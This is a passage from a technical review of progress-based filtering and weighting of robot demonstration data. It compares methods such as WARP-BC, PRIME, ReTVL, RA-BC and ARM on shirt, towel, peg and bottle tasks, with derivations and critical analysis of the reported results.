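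The claimed 18-fold improvement is in throughput on the middle dataset, where WARP-BC made 27.4 successful folds per hour and the other policy made 1.5. Each failed trial counts as the full 240 seconds, so having fewer failures also reduced WARP-BC's total time. It had 9.5 times as many successes in about half the time. The ratio is imprecise because the lower figure comes from just two successes. With three, the improvement would have been about 12-fold, and with one, about 36-fold. On the shortest episodes, where both policies always succeeded, WARP-BC was 1.8 times as fast.

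As WARP-BC's filtered data grew from 12.9 hours to 24.5 and then 31.4, successes fell from 20 to 14 and throughput fell by 71%. If the smallest and largest datasets gave equally good policies, a gap in successes at least this large would occur about 2% of the time by Fisher's exact test. Each dataset includes the smaller ones, and the same fixed estimator scored all of them, so the larger datasets keep every chunk that passes the filter in the 60-second dataset and add only chunks with a velocity above 1. The decline therefore suggests that velocity doesn't capture everything that matters about a chunk.

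Fast chunks from slow episodes therefore seem to be worse training data than fast chunks from fast episodes. The chunks from slow episodes may include more quick repairs of avoidable mistakes. Or WARP-RM, which was trained on episodes under a minute, may make more errors on longer ones.

Yu and colleagues also tried a threshold of 0 on the middle dataset, which kept 97% of the chunks. The policy succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, barely more than plain cloning. Training apparently still weighted the remaining chunks by velocity, so deleting what looked like setbacks and giving slow chunks less weight was not enough. Nearly all the benefit came from deleting chunks with velocities between 0 and 1, which made up 63% of all chunks. Many of them must have contained slow but useful work.

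### Retention as a confound

That result complicates comparisons between methods, because a method can look better just by cutting more. Yu and colleagues compared WARP-BC with SARM's weighting and two other methods, SCIZOR and DemInf, on real shirts. SCIZOR uses a model that learns, without annotations, to predict the time between two frames. DemInf doesn't estimate progress at all. It selects whole episodes by mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Because SARM needs annotated stages, all four methods also received 867 annotated episodes. These are the results with episodes of up to 90 seconds:

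| Method | Chunks kept | Successes | Mean time when successful | Folds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 66.6% | 2 of 20 | 156.0 s | 1.6 |
| SCIZOR | 66.7% | 2 of 20 | 206.2 s | 1.5 |
| DemInf | 33.7% | 18 of 20 | 115.8 s | 25.3 |
| WARP-BC | 33.7% | 20 of 20 | 80.7 s | 44.6 |

The two methods that kept one third of the data succeeded, while the two that kept two thirds failed. Yu and colleagues acknowledge the difference in retention, but they don't report results for SARM or SCIZOR at 34% on this task, so it's unclear from the table whether those methods had worse scores or thresholds that were too lenient. Strict filtering seems to matter mainly when there is a lot to remove. With episodes of up to 60 seconds, WARP-BC succeeded 20 times and the other three methods 19 times each, even though retention ranged from 46% to 79%.

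The comparison between WARP-BC and DemInf is fairer because both kept the same share of the data. Their success counts are too close to show which is more reliable, but WARP-BC folded 1.8 times as many shirts per hour. DemInf's selection of whole episodes was thus enough to fold the shirt, and WARP-BC's selection of chunks by progress seems to have sped up the folding.

Yu and colleagues then had every method keep 31.5% of the data in a simulated task of putting bottles in a bin. They tested each policy on the same 512 scenes, with six bottles and about 60 seconds per scene.

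| Method | Chunks kept | Bottles per scene | Bottles per hour | Scenes with all six placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP-BC | 31.5% | 4.53 | 290 | 25.0% |
| DemInf | 31.5% | 4.33 | 271 | 18.8% |
| SCIZOR | 31.5% | 4.30 | 270 | 19.1% |
| SARM with exact stage boundaries | 31.5% | 4.19 | 265 | 20.5% |
| ReWiND | 31.5% | 3.78 | 231 | 9.4% |
| Random selection | 31.5% | 3.77 | 230 | 10.9% |
| Plain cloning | 100% | 3.89 | 237 | 9.4% |

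In simulation, SCIZOR and DemInf perform equally well when they keep the same share of the data, although on shirts they had 2 and 18 successes respectively. SCIZOR's threshold on shirts was most likely too lenient, and SARM's may have been too. This evidence is indirect because the simulation used a different task and different demonstrations, and plain cloning never collapsed there.

Using a smaller dataset does not help by itself. Random selection leaves the proportion of bad chunks unchanged, and the policy trained on the selected chunks did slightly worse than plain cloning. A strict cut helps only if the score is informative. Filtering with ReWiND, an estimator trained with elapsed time as its label, did no better than random selection here.

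WARP-BC keeps a modest lead over DemInf in this fairer test, at 19 bottles per hour (95% confidence interval 9 to 29). The interval covers variation between scenes but not between training runs. When Yu and colleagues retrained both methods from another random seed, WARP-BC led 287 to 261. Checking the other methods takes more work, because the public release, *WARP-RM paper simulation policy checkpoints*, contains only the plain and WARP-BC policies.

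The simulated version of WARP-BC is binary, meaning that every chunk that passes has the same weight, so its 22% gain in throughput over plain cloning comes from selection alone. On real shirts, with the middle dataset, the binary version succeeded 16 times and folded 18.0 shirts per hour, while the version with velocity weights succeeded 19 times and folded 27.4 per hour. A difference in successes at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Plain cloning succeeded twice, so most of the improvement in successes comes from discarding chunks.

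The filter also helped on a second real task, in which the robot had 90 seconds to put four bottles in a bin. WARP-BC kept 30.6% of the chunks and placed 74 of 80 bottles, while plain cloning placed 59.

### When a millimeter matters

Inserting a peg is a harder case for a progress estimator than folding a shirt, because the images just before a good insertion and just before a jam look almost the same. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally*, introduce PRIME, which measures progress as the distance still to go. It treats every recorded frame as a point in a graph. Links connect consecutive frames in a demonstration, and they also connect frames from different demonstrations if the gripper is in nearly the same position and the images look alike. The length of a link depends mainly on how far the gripper moves. If $d(s_t)$ is the length of the shortest path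 from the state at time $t$ to any successful ending, the gain of a chunk of $H$ actions is

$$r_t = d(s_t) - d(s_{t+H})$$

A gripper that drifts sideways from the hole gets farther from success even as time passes, so its gain is negative. The method can detect this because it compares demonstrations, and another operator's recording contains the shorter route. It needs recordings that pass through similar positions. It also relies on the gripper's position being a good indicator of the state of the task, which is more true for a peg than for a shirt.

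Wang and colleagues summarize their case with three success rates for peg insertion: 50% without filtering, 66.7% after removing low-quality episodes, and 100% with step-level filtering. Each policy had 30 trials, so these are presumably 15, 20 and 30 successes. Chance could easily explain the first improvement, since two equally good policies would differ by at least five successes about 30% of the time, but it is very unlikely to explain the second.

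The detailed results support only part of this sequence. On the harder of the two peg tasks, plain cloning reached 66.7% with expert demonstrations, and PRIME reached 100% with the same demonstrations. Plain cloning with noisy demonstrations reached 20%, and the 50% doesn't appear among the plain-cloning results for that task. The gain from selecting steps within good episodes is therefore well documented, but it's not clear which data the 50% policy was trained on.

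The step-level filtering in these experiments doesn't delete anything, either. PRIME changes how often the training code draws each chunk:

$$\text{Prob}(r_t) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\min(r_t,\,0.1)}{0.05}\right)$$

A chunk that gains 0.1 in progress appears in training 7.4 times as often as one that stalls and 55 times as often as one that loses 0.1. Chunks that lose progress therefore become rare in training, but some still appear.

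Wang and colleagues applied the same sampling rule to other estimators' scores. On the expert demonstrations of the harder peg task, measuring progress by elapsed time gave 33.3% success and SARM gave 46.7%, both below the 66.7% of plain cloning. A separate test used 120 pairs of images with small differences that decide whether an insertion works, such as a peg just above the hole and a peg that has drifted off it. PRIME ordered 92.5% of the pairs correctly, elapsed time 70.0% and SARM 67.5%, where guessing would give 50%. An estimator that is only a little better than guessing at the critical moment can apparently remove so much good data that the policy performs worse than it would with no selection.

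### Cutting the mistake and keeping the correction

Some chunks contain both a mistake and its correction. In the shirt example, the drop fills the fourth second and the recovery fills the fifth. At 30 frames per second, with a new chunk starting at every frame, 29 chunks begin during the drop and end during the recovery. Suppose the estimator is perfect and progress falls and rises at a steady rate. The number of mixed chunks that survive then depends on the rule:

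| Rule for keeping a chunk | Mixed chunks kept | Average share of drop actions in them |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity at the last frame above 1 | 29 of 29 | 50% |
| Positive gain over the chunk | 14 of 29 | 25% |
| Average velocity over the chunk above 1 | 6 of 29 | 12% |
| No actions from the drop | 0 of 29 | none |

Under the strictest rule, the first action of the recovery appears only in the chunk that starts with it, instead of the usual 30 chunks. The policy gets about half the usual training on the first second of the recovery, and the reduction is largest for the earliest actions, where the gripper turns back toward the shirt.

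WARP-BC uses the rule in the first row, which keeps more of the drop than the other rules do. Its real scores are blurrier than those in this example because each velocity spans 1.5 seconds. The rule still did best in the shirt-folding comparison of scores. Perhaps drops are too rare in that data to matter much. When Yu and colleagues compared velocities with annotations, velocity was lower in 23 of 24 mistakes than in matched productive stretches, but they didn't run this check on recoveries.

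Marking the boundary by hand is difficult. In *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three annotators mark when each mistake began, when the operator began to correct it and when the correction was complete. The annotators' times differed on average by 0.51 seconds for the start of the mistake, 0.19 seconds for the start of the correction and 0.66 seconds for the end of the correction, which is a large part of a one-second chunk.

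Their method, ReTVL, therefore uses only the start of the correction. This takes about 43 seconds of an annotator's time per episode, and 30 episodes are enough to train the estimator for a task. Away from corrections, the label is elapsed time, as in simpler estimators. Around each correction, the estimator learns from pairs of moments. A moment up to 2.4 seconds before or after the start of the correction should have a higher value than the start itself, and the values on each side should rise with distance from it. If $V_+$ is the prediction for the moment that should be higher and $V_-$ the prediction for the other, the loss for the pair is

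$$-\,w\,\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V_+ - V_-}{0.1}\right), \qquad w = e^{-d/6}$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the distance from the start of the correction to the farther moment, in frames at five per second. The loss shrinks as the prediction for the better moment rises above the other. The factor $w$ reduces the influence of moments far from the correction, where it's less certain that anything was wrong yet.

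The result is a V-shaped dip in predicted progress, with negative gains during the mistake and positive gains during the correction. Qin and colleagues also tried adding such dips to the progress labels, but this worked much less well. On held-out episodes, predicted progress at the start of a correction was below its average over the preceding second in 74% of cases for ReTVL and 49% for the version whose labels included dips.

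The same experiment shows why rank correlation is a weak way to judge estimators. An estimator can put a video's frames in almost perfect order and still miss nearly every mistake in it. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, had the highest correlation with time on clean successes, 0.994, but passed the test just described in only 9% of cases.

To train policies, Qin and colleagues turned the gains into weights between 0 and 1, using a rule similar to SARM's. Chunks from corrections kept an average weight of 0.64 with ReTVL and 0.44 with RECAP-Value, an estimator trained on the time remaining until success. Of the chunks that annotators marked as harmful, 21% still had some weight with ReTVL, compared with 74% with RECAP-Value and 90% with Robometer. ReTVL also mistakenly gave zero weight to about 15% of the chunks from successful episodes. A chunk centered on the bottom of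 the dip has a gain near zero and gets an intermediate weight, so mixed chunks stay in the data with less influence.

Each policy had 20 trials on each of four tasks: picking up a spoon, stacking blocks, folding a towel and putting an object in a drawer. Over all 80 trials, plain cloning succeeded 33 times, weighting with RECAP-Value 50 times and weighting with ReTVL 64 times. ReTVL led on every task. However, it had learned from human marks that RECAP-Value didn't have, so the comparison measures the effect of those marks as well as the method. Qin and colleagues also left out mistakes without a clean repair, such as failed corrections and objects that fell out of reach. Such mistakes are common in ordinary recordings, and they don't fit the pattern of a dip in progress followed by a full rebound.

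When a person takes over from a robot that is acting on its own, the takeover marks the start of the correction, so no one has to annotate it. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) uses these takeovers to find the bad segment that came before. Its method, PACT, runs a small progress estimator over each successful episode that contains a takeover. The bad segment starts where predicted progress falls by more than 0.045 within the next four steps. It ends where predicted progress begins to rise for three steps in a row, or just before the takeover if that doesn't happen.

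PACT then keeps the whole episode. It lowers the critic's training targets for actions in the bad segment, so that the eventual success doesn't give them high values, and leaves the targets for the human correction unchanged. The reduction grows from 5% of its full size at the start of the segment to 100% at the end. This gradual increase accounts for uncertainty about when a mistake begins, which ReTVL's annotators also faced.

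In five real tasks, PACT raised average success from 58.0% to 82.5%. The robot kept collecting new experience throughout, so these results don't show how well the rule would work for cutting segments from a fixed dataset. There is some evidence that the rule marks the right segments. In those it marked, the gripper's direction differed from that of the nearest demonstration by an average of 64 to 83 degrees, depending on the task, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere.

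The rule could also be run on recorded demonstrations, using the fall and rise of predicted progress to mark where to cut, but the margin would have to be chosen carefully. In the shirt example, the drop lowers progress by 0.03, which is too little to trigger the rule. A smaller margin would catch the drop, but estimator noise would trigger the rule more often during steady work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that any error in locating a segment can affect what the critic learns.

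## Weighting the behavior cloning loss by progress gain

Filtering either keeps or deletes each chunk, while weighting can keep a doubtful chunk but give it less influence. This is useful for slow progress and short pauses, which are hard to judge from the gain alone. Most later projects copy or adapt RA-BC, a weighting rule from Chen and colleagues.

### From gains to weights

RA-BC turns a chunk's gain $g$ into a weight in three steps.

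1. Update a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the gains so far in training. If the mean is negative, use zero instead, so that the scale never centers on setbacks.
2. Place the gain on a straight ramp that rises from 0, at two standard deviations below the mean, to 1, at two above:

$$\tilde{w} = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{g - (\mu - 2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

3. Override the ramp for clearly good and clearly bad chunks, using a threshold $\kappa$:

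$$w = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g > \kappa \\ \tilde{w} & \text{if } 0 \le g \le \kappa \\ 0 & \text{if } g < 0 \end{cases}$$

The loss is then averaged over the batch using these weights. Because the weighted sum is divided by the sum of the weights, a batch with few useful chunks still produces a training step of normal size.

The threshold $\kappa$ effectively sets a required pace. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.01, the pace needed to finish an episode in 83 seconds. In the 180 hours of episodes that took two minutes or more, the average gain per chunk is below 0.007. Chunks therefore get full weight when the operator is working much faster than usual.

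The same threshold would be far too low for a short task. In a 20-second task, an average 0.83-second chunk gains 0.042, so almost every chunk of real work would get full weight. In its guide to Chen and colleagues' method, the open-source robot-learning library LeRobot therefore recommends checking the average weight during training. A healthy average is between 0.3 and 0.8. If it is close to 1, the guide suggests raising $\kappa$ to about one standard deviation above the mean gain.

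Mao and colleagues use a simpler rule in ARM, with the ramp but not the overrides, and compute the mean and standard deviation from the current batch. They also correct each gain for episode length, as described earlier.

In the five seconds of shirt folding, the gains have a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.0245, so the ramp runs from −0.039 to 0.059. With $\kappa$ at 0.01 and an episode of average length, the two rules give these weights:

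| Chunk | Gain | RA-BC weight | RA-BC share of total weight | ARM weight | ARM share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advance | +0.04 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.81 | 32% |
| 2. Slow advance | +0.01 | 0.50 | 17% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 3. Stall | 0.00 | 0.40 | 14% | 0.40 | 16% |
| 4. Drop | −0.03 | 0.00 | 0% | 0.09 | 4% |
| 5. Recovery | +0.03 | 1.00 | 35% | 0.70 | 28% |

RA-BC removes the drop and gives the recovery full weight, which is what a careful curator would want. But the stall keeps 40% of full weight, nearly as much as the work on the hem. On the ramp, a gain of zero always gets a weight of

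$$0.5 - \frac{\mu}{4\sigma}$$

as long as the result isn't negative. A stall gets no weight only if the mean gain is at least twice the standard deviation, which requires very steady demonstrations. As the data gets messier, $\sigma$ grows relative to $\mu$ and the weight of a stall approaches one half. The ramp is therefore most lenient toward stalls in the datasets that probably contain the most of them.

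RA-BC's weight also jumps at zero predicted gain, from 0 for a stall predicted at −0.0001 to 0.40 for one predicted at exactly 0.00. If the estimator's errors are small and equally likely to be positive or negative, stalls get an average weight of about 0.20. Cao and colleagues set their cutoff for zero weight slightly below zero gain, so stalls reliably get their intermediate weight of 0.5.

It isn't clear which rule Mao and colleagues used. They describe the ramp as filtering out regressive data, but their formula still gives the drop a weight of 0.09. If gains are normally distributed, the ramp reaches zero for only about 2% of chunks. Their list of training settings gives a stricter rule: a weight of 1 for gains above 0.01 and 0 for gains of zero or less. If the ramp sets the weights in between, the five weights would be 1, 0.50, 0, 0 and 1, so the stall and the drop would both be excluded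 from training.

### How much data the weights leave

Unequal weights make a training step noisier because it depends more heavily on a few chunks. The effective sample size measures this effect:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2}$$

If the losses of different chunks vary independently and by the same amount, a weighted average of $n$ chunks is as noisy as a plain average of $n_{\text{eff}}$ chunks, where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective sample size. The RA-BC weights add up to 2.90 and their squares to 2.41, so $n_{\text{eff}}$ is 2.90²/2.41, or about 3.5 for the 5 chunks. At the same ratio, a weighted batch of 32 chunks would be as noisy as a plain batch of 22.

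For ARM's formula the result is 4.0 of 5, and it would be almost the same for any dataset. The ramp rescales every set of gains to an average weight of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Unless many chunks fall off the ends of the ramp, the effective share is always

$$\frac{0.5^2}{0.5^2 + 0.25^2} = 0.8$$

The ramp therefore reweights a set of excellent demonstrations as strongly as a set of poor ones. It is also much milder than WARP-BC's filter, which removes about two thirds of the chunks on shirts.

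### The policy that weighted cloning aims for

Suppose the policy can represent any probabilities, and the data is unlimited. Let $\beta(a \mid s)$ be the behavior policy, the probability that the demonstrators take action $a$ in state $s$. Let $\bar{w}(s,a)$ be the average weight of that action in that state, since the same action doesn't always lead to the same gain. For each state, weighted cloning chooses the probabilities $\pi(a \mid s)$ that minimize

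$$-\sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,\bar{w}(s,a)\,\log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one action to another can't reduce the loss, so the ratio $\beta\bar{w}/\pi$ must be the same for every action. This gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\,\bar{w}(s,a)}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \beta(a \mid s)\,\bar{w}(s,a)$$

The ideal policy multiplies each action's probability under the behavior policy by the action's average weight, then rescales the results. Many current robot policies generate actions by diffusion or flow matching and don't minimize this loss directly. They still have the same target, because weighting a chunk has the same effect on average as changing how often it appears in the data.

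The ten operators at the shirt's hem show how large the effect can be. With ten closings and nine waits in the data, a plainly cloned policy waits with a probability of 47%. If closing has a weight of 1 and waiting a weight of 0.40, the probability becomes

$$\frac{9 \times 0.40}{10 \times 1 + 9 \times 0.40} = \frac{3.6}{13.6} \approx 26\%$$

If the policy decides once per second, its average wait falls from 0.9 to 0.36 seconds. A policy trained with squared error closes the gripper at 74% of full speed instead of 53%. Some hesitation remains because the nine chunks of weight 0.40 still have a total weight of 3.6.

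Weighting can only shift probability among actions that someone demonstrated. If no operator closed the gripper at the hem, no choice of weights would make the ideal policy close it there. Among the demonstrated actions, weighting shifts probability toward those with higher weights, so the average weight of the ideal policy's actions is at least as high as that of the demonstrators' actions. In this example, the average rises from 0.72 to 0.84.

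But the weights reflect progress over only the next chunk. In ARM's towel episode, the robot has to pull at the towel's edge before the last fold, and this pull briefly lowers progress. If every operator does this, and the rule gives negative gains a weight of zero, then $Z(s)$ is zero and the formula has no solution at that state. The policy gets no training there and relies on what it learned in similar states. A small positive weight for setbacks, as in ARM's formula, avoids this.

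Mao and colleagues present their loss as a form of offline reinforcement learning in the style of AWR, with ARM supplying the advantage. It only partly resembles AWR, because it compares each gain with the average of the whole batch instead of the average in the same state, and its weights grow linearly with the advantage instead of exponentially.

### Careful work can lose emphasis

The ideal policy depends only on the relative weights of actions in the same state, because multiplying all the weights in a state by the same number also multiplies $Z(s)$, and the number cancels. If every operator straightens the hem slowly, halving the weight of that work doesn't change what the ideal policy does at the hem.

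Real policies have limited capacity and training time, so they don't reach the ideal in every state. In the total loss, each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs multiplied by $Z(s)$, its average weight, so the network learns most from states where progress is fast. This effect could be large because Chen and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, for 40,000 steps. Camera images also almost never repeat exactly, so a policy always has to generalize from one state to another.

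Suppose half of a recording is quick work with gains of 0.02 per chunk, and the other half is careful work with gains of 0.004. With the mean and standard deviation from the shirt example, RA-BC gives the quick chunks a weight of 1 and the careful ones 0.44, so the careful half gets only 31% of the total weight.

The rule also distinguishes less between good and bad actions during careful work. If one way of lining up a grasp gains 0.004 and another gains 0.002, their weights are 0.44 and 0.42, so weighting raises the probability of the better one relative to the other by only 5%. Two actions that gain 0.016 and 0.008 have the same ratio of gains, but their weights are 1 and 0.48, so weighting about doubles the relative probability of the better one.

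SARM's progress scale limits this problem somewhat, because average gains are about the same in every stage. The weighting therefore de-emphasizes slow moments within a stage and unusually difficult episodes. Flattening covers 25% of the scale, so if a badly tangled shirt takes a minute to flatten, each chunk gains only about 0.0035, even if the operator works perfectly.

### T-shirts

Chen and colleagues also trained a policy on all 200 hours of shirt folding with RA-BC and SARM. The two policies described earlier used plain behavior cloning, one on the same 200 hours and the other on the 20 hours of short episodes. All the policies started from π0, a pretrained robot model. The researchers tested each policy on red, blue and black shirts, four times per color, and allowed three minutes when the shirt started flattened and five when it started crumpled.

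| Start | Training steps | Plain cloning, 200 hours | Plain cloning, 20 hours | RA-BC, 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened | 20,000 | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Flattened | 40,000 | 1 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Crumpled | 20,000 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Crumpled | 40,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

Every policy picked up a shirt and moved it to the center of the table in all 12 trials, so plain behavior cloning had learned basic handling but failed at the longer parts of the task.

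RA-BC's small lead over the duration filter from a flattened start could be due to chance, but its lead of 8 successes to 0 from a crumpled start is too large for chance to be a likely cause. RA-BC can use the good moments of long episodes, which the duration filter cannot, and this advantage seems to have outweighed any reduction in the weight given to slow flattening.

The shirts differed in difficulty. From a crumpled start, the RA-BC policies succeeded in all 8 trials with the blue shirt across the two checkpoints, but in only 6 of 16 with the red and black ones. Twelve trials with three shirts are therefore weaker evidence about other shirts than twelve trials with twelve shirts would be.

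Each policy also trained for only 40,000 steps. At 32 chunks per step, that is about 1.3 million chunks, while 200 hours of video at 30 frames per second contain 21.6 million possible starting frames. Plain cloning drew one chunk for every 17 frames of the full set and one for every 1.7 frames of the 20-hour set. From the flattened start, all three policies did better after 40,000 steps than after 20,000, so longer training might have changed the gaps between them.

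Chen and colleagues also report that RA-BC's training loss falls more slowly at first than plain cloning's but ends lower. They take this as a sign that the weights remove conflicting examples. But the two losses are averages over different mixtures of chunks. If fast, decisive actions are easier to predict, the weighted loss will be lower even for the same policy.

The choice of estimator matters a lot, since the same rule led to far fewer successes with a weaker one. The result also hasn't carried over reliably to other shirt data. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, SARM's weights led to only 2 successes in 20 trials, possibly because the threshold was too lenient or the time limit was a minute shorter.

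### Towels

Mao and colleagues tested ARM on a two-armed robot that takes one towel from a pile, flattens it, folds it four times and puts it in a box within 120 seconds. Their 972 episodes total 20 hours, and every policy started from the same pretrained model, GR00T N1.5.

| Estimator | Weighting rule | Success rate | Towels per hour | Folding precision (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain cloning | 62.1% | 18 | 2.2 |
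| SARM | RA-BC | 78.5% | 24 | 2.7 |
| ARM | RA-BC | 92.3% | not reported | not reported |
| ARM | ARM's rule | 99.4% | 32 | 3.6 |

Changing the estimator from SARM to ARM while keeping the RA-BC weighting rule added 13.8 percentage points, and then changing the rule added another 7.1. In this experiment, better progress estimates seem to have mattered more than a better rule. The new rule differs from RA-BC in several ways, including the correction for episode length and the treatment of setbacks and fast chunks, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

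Mao and colleagues don't report the number of trials. If each trial counts as a success or a failure, a rate of 99.4% requires at least 154 trials (153 successes and one failure). If every policy had that many trials, all the differences in the table would be convincing, but the other policies may have had fewer.

They attribute the higher throughput to more decisive movements, but most of the increase seems to come from fewer failures. If only successful towels count toward throughput, plain cloning made about 29 attempts per hour and the ARM policy about 32, an increase of 11%, while the success rate rose by 60%. Average folding precision also rises when more towels are finished, even if the finished ones are no neater, because unfinished folds score between 0 and 2 and finished ones between 3 and 5.

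### Smaller effects in simulation

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysVAM*, found a much smaller benefit in a simulation where a robot has to grasp moving objects. Their estimator predicts a value between −1 and 1, with high values for states that lead to success. They compute the gain $g$ over eight steps and use it to weight a chunk of 32:

$$w = \text{clip}\!\left(1 + \frac{\max(g, 0)}{m},\ 1,\ 4\right)$$

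where $m$ is the average of the positive gains. This rule emphasizes progress without removing anything, since stalls and setbacks keep a weight of 1. For the five shirt chunks, the weights would be 2.50, 1.38, 1.00, 1.00 and 2.13, and the drop would keep 12.5% of the total weight, compared with 20% in plain cloning.

Averaged over ten objects and three random seeds, weighting raised success from 58.83% to 61.50%. Six objects improved and four got worse. Success on the cup rose by 21 points, while the other nine objects gained only 0.6 points on average. The average trial also became longer, from 8.23 to 8.88 seconds, although speed is one of the main benefits to expect from weighting by progress. The number of trials is uncertain. The standard protocol has 20 trials per object and seed, but the reported 66% success on avocados would then mean 39.6 successes out of 60.

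Poor estimates probably don't explain the small gain. In 220 grasp attempts, the predicted value rose around 96 of 119 successful lifts and fell around 77 of 101 missed grasps. For 28 missed grasps in episodes that later succeeded, the predicted value fell in 19 cases, even though the training labels rose in all 28.

More likely, the weighting had little to fix, because the policy learned its actions only from successful episodes and already used the estimator's internal features as an input. The rule was also mild, which may have contributed. Strictly positive weights can still help on real robots. In *TOPReward* (2026), a policy trained with positive weights from progress increments beat plain cloning on all six real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 10 trials per task.

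A small replication of RA-BC also had mixed results. Dimios45, in *packsarm*, trained policies on 50 demonstrations of a simulated robot passing a cube from one arm to the other. RA-BC raised the success rate of one type of policy, Diffusion Policy, from 8% to 24%, but lowered that of another, ACT, from 68% to 62%. The project summary, *Stage-Aware Reward Modeling for Robot Manipulation*, suggests that ACT had less to gain because its 100-step action chunks already capture long, coherent movements. The evaluation command runs 50 episodes, so the differences amount to eight and three episodes, which is weak evidence either way.

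### Does weighting add anything to curated data?

Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) is a useful independent test of RA-BC because the company didn't invent the method and also reports its unsuccessful experiments. Its operators recorded 5,688 episodes (131 hours) of shirt folding on eight two-armed robots. Hugging Face trained policies in 11 experiments and tested each in 20 rollouts, 10 with a shirt laid flat and 10 with a crumpled one.

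It trained SARM without stage annotations, treating the whole task as a single stage with a progress label that rose evenly with elapsed time. Chen and colleagues designed SARM's stages to avoid such labels, so the experiments tested the RA-BC rule with a cruder estimator than the original.

The average episode lasted 83 seconds, so the average one-second chunk gained about 0.012 in progress. In the main experiment on the full dataset, Hugging Face set $\kappa$ to 0.0215, the pace of an episode that finishes in 47 seconds. This threshold is stricter than 0.01, which would have been below the average gain.

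The results below are for policies based on π0.5, a successor to π0. Some of these policies use relative actions, meaning they predict movements relative to the robot's current position instead of fixed target positions.

| Training data | Starting model | Changes listed | Flat shirt | Crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | π0.5 | None | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Full | π0.5 | Relative actions | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
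| Full | π0.5 | Relative actions and RA-BC | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Curated | Full-data policy with relative actions | Curated data only | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Curated | Full-data policy with relative actions | Relative actions and RA-BC | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Curated | Full-data policy with relative actions and RA-BC | Relative actions and RA-BC | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

On the full dataset, adding RA-BC to relative actions produced one more success in 20 rollouts. Hugging Face's statistical test detected no difference among the policies trained on that data, and none folded a crumpled shirt.

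The company then built a dataset of 1,200 episodes, about 30 hours, by combining the best existing recordings with new ones in which all operators used the same folding technique. The policy trained on the full data with RA-BC had succeeded in 8 of 20 rollouts. After more training on the curated data, it succeeded in 18 of 20, the best result of any policy. Hugging Face concludes that data quality mattered most, and this comparison is the most direct support for that conclusion.

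The other results complicate that conclusion. Without RA-BC, training on curated data alone raised successes only from 7 to 8 of 20. With RA-BC and relative actions, the total was 15. RA-BC may therefore have contributed a lot once the data was consistent enough for the policy to fold a crumpled shirt at all.

Relative actions could also explain that gap. Hugging Face lists them as a change for the policy that succeeded 15 times but not for the one that succeeded 8 times. If the weaker policy went back to fixed target positions after learning relative ones, it had to learn to output a different quantity, which could have made it perform much worse. Telling these explanations apart would require training two policies on the curated data with relative actions, one with RA-BC and one without.

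The starting point may matter too. The policies with 15 and 18 successes had the same final training, but only the one with 18 had first been trained with RA-BC on the full dataset. The gap is three rollouts, and Hugging Face's test doesn't distinguish the two policies.

The policy trained on curated data without RA-BC may also have benefited from progress estimates, because Hugging Face used SARM's scores to rank episodes as well as to weight chunks. It selected recordings for consistent technique and clear progress. So the experiments compare two ways of favoring good demonstrations more than they test whether using an estimator helps.

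## Using progress gains as advantages in offline reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues chose RA-BC's ramp and thresholds by hand. Offline reinforcement learning derives the weights from the goal of doing better than the demonstrators while staying close to what they did. This gives advantage-weighted regression (AWR), where a chunk's weight grows exponentially with its advantage over the behavior policy's average. Several recent methods replace the advantage with a progress gain, which works for some estimators and fails for others, depending on what they predict.

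### Where the exponential comes from

For a single state $s$, let $\beta(a \mid s)$ again be the behavior policy, and let $A(s,a)$ be the advantage of action $a$. AWR looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;-\; \eta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)}$$

The first sum is the new policy's expected advantage. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ matches $\beta$ and grows as they differ more. The temperature $\eta$ sets how much advantage the policy must gain to offset a given divergence from the data.

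At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one action to another changes nothing, so the derivative with respect to $\pi(a \mid s)$ has the same value $c$ for every action:

$$A(s,a) - \eta\left(\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} + 1\right) = c$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{\beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(A(s,a)/\eta\big)}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

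A network can learn this policy from the recordings. The recorded actions already occur with probability $\beta$, so multiplying each one's cloning loss by $\exp(A/\eta)$ has the same effect as sampling from $\pi^*$. Implementations usually omit $Z(s)$. This changes how much each state counts in training but not the ideal action probabilities in that state. AWR is therefore cloning with a particular weight, and it too is limited to demonstrated actions.

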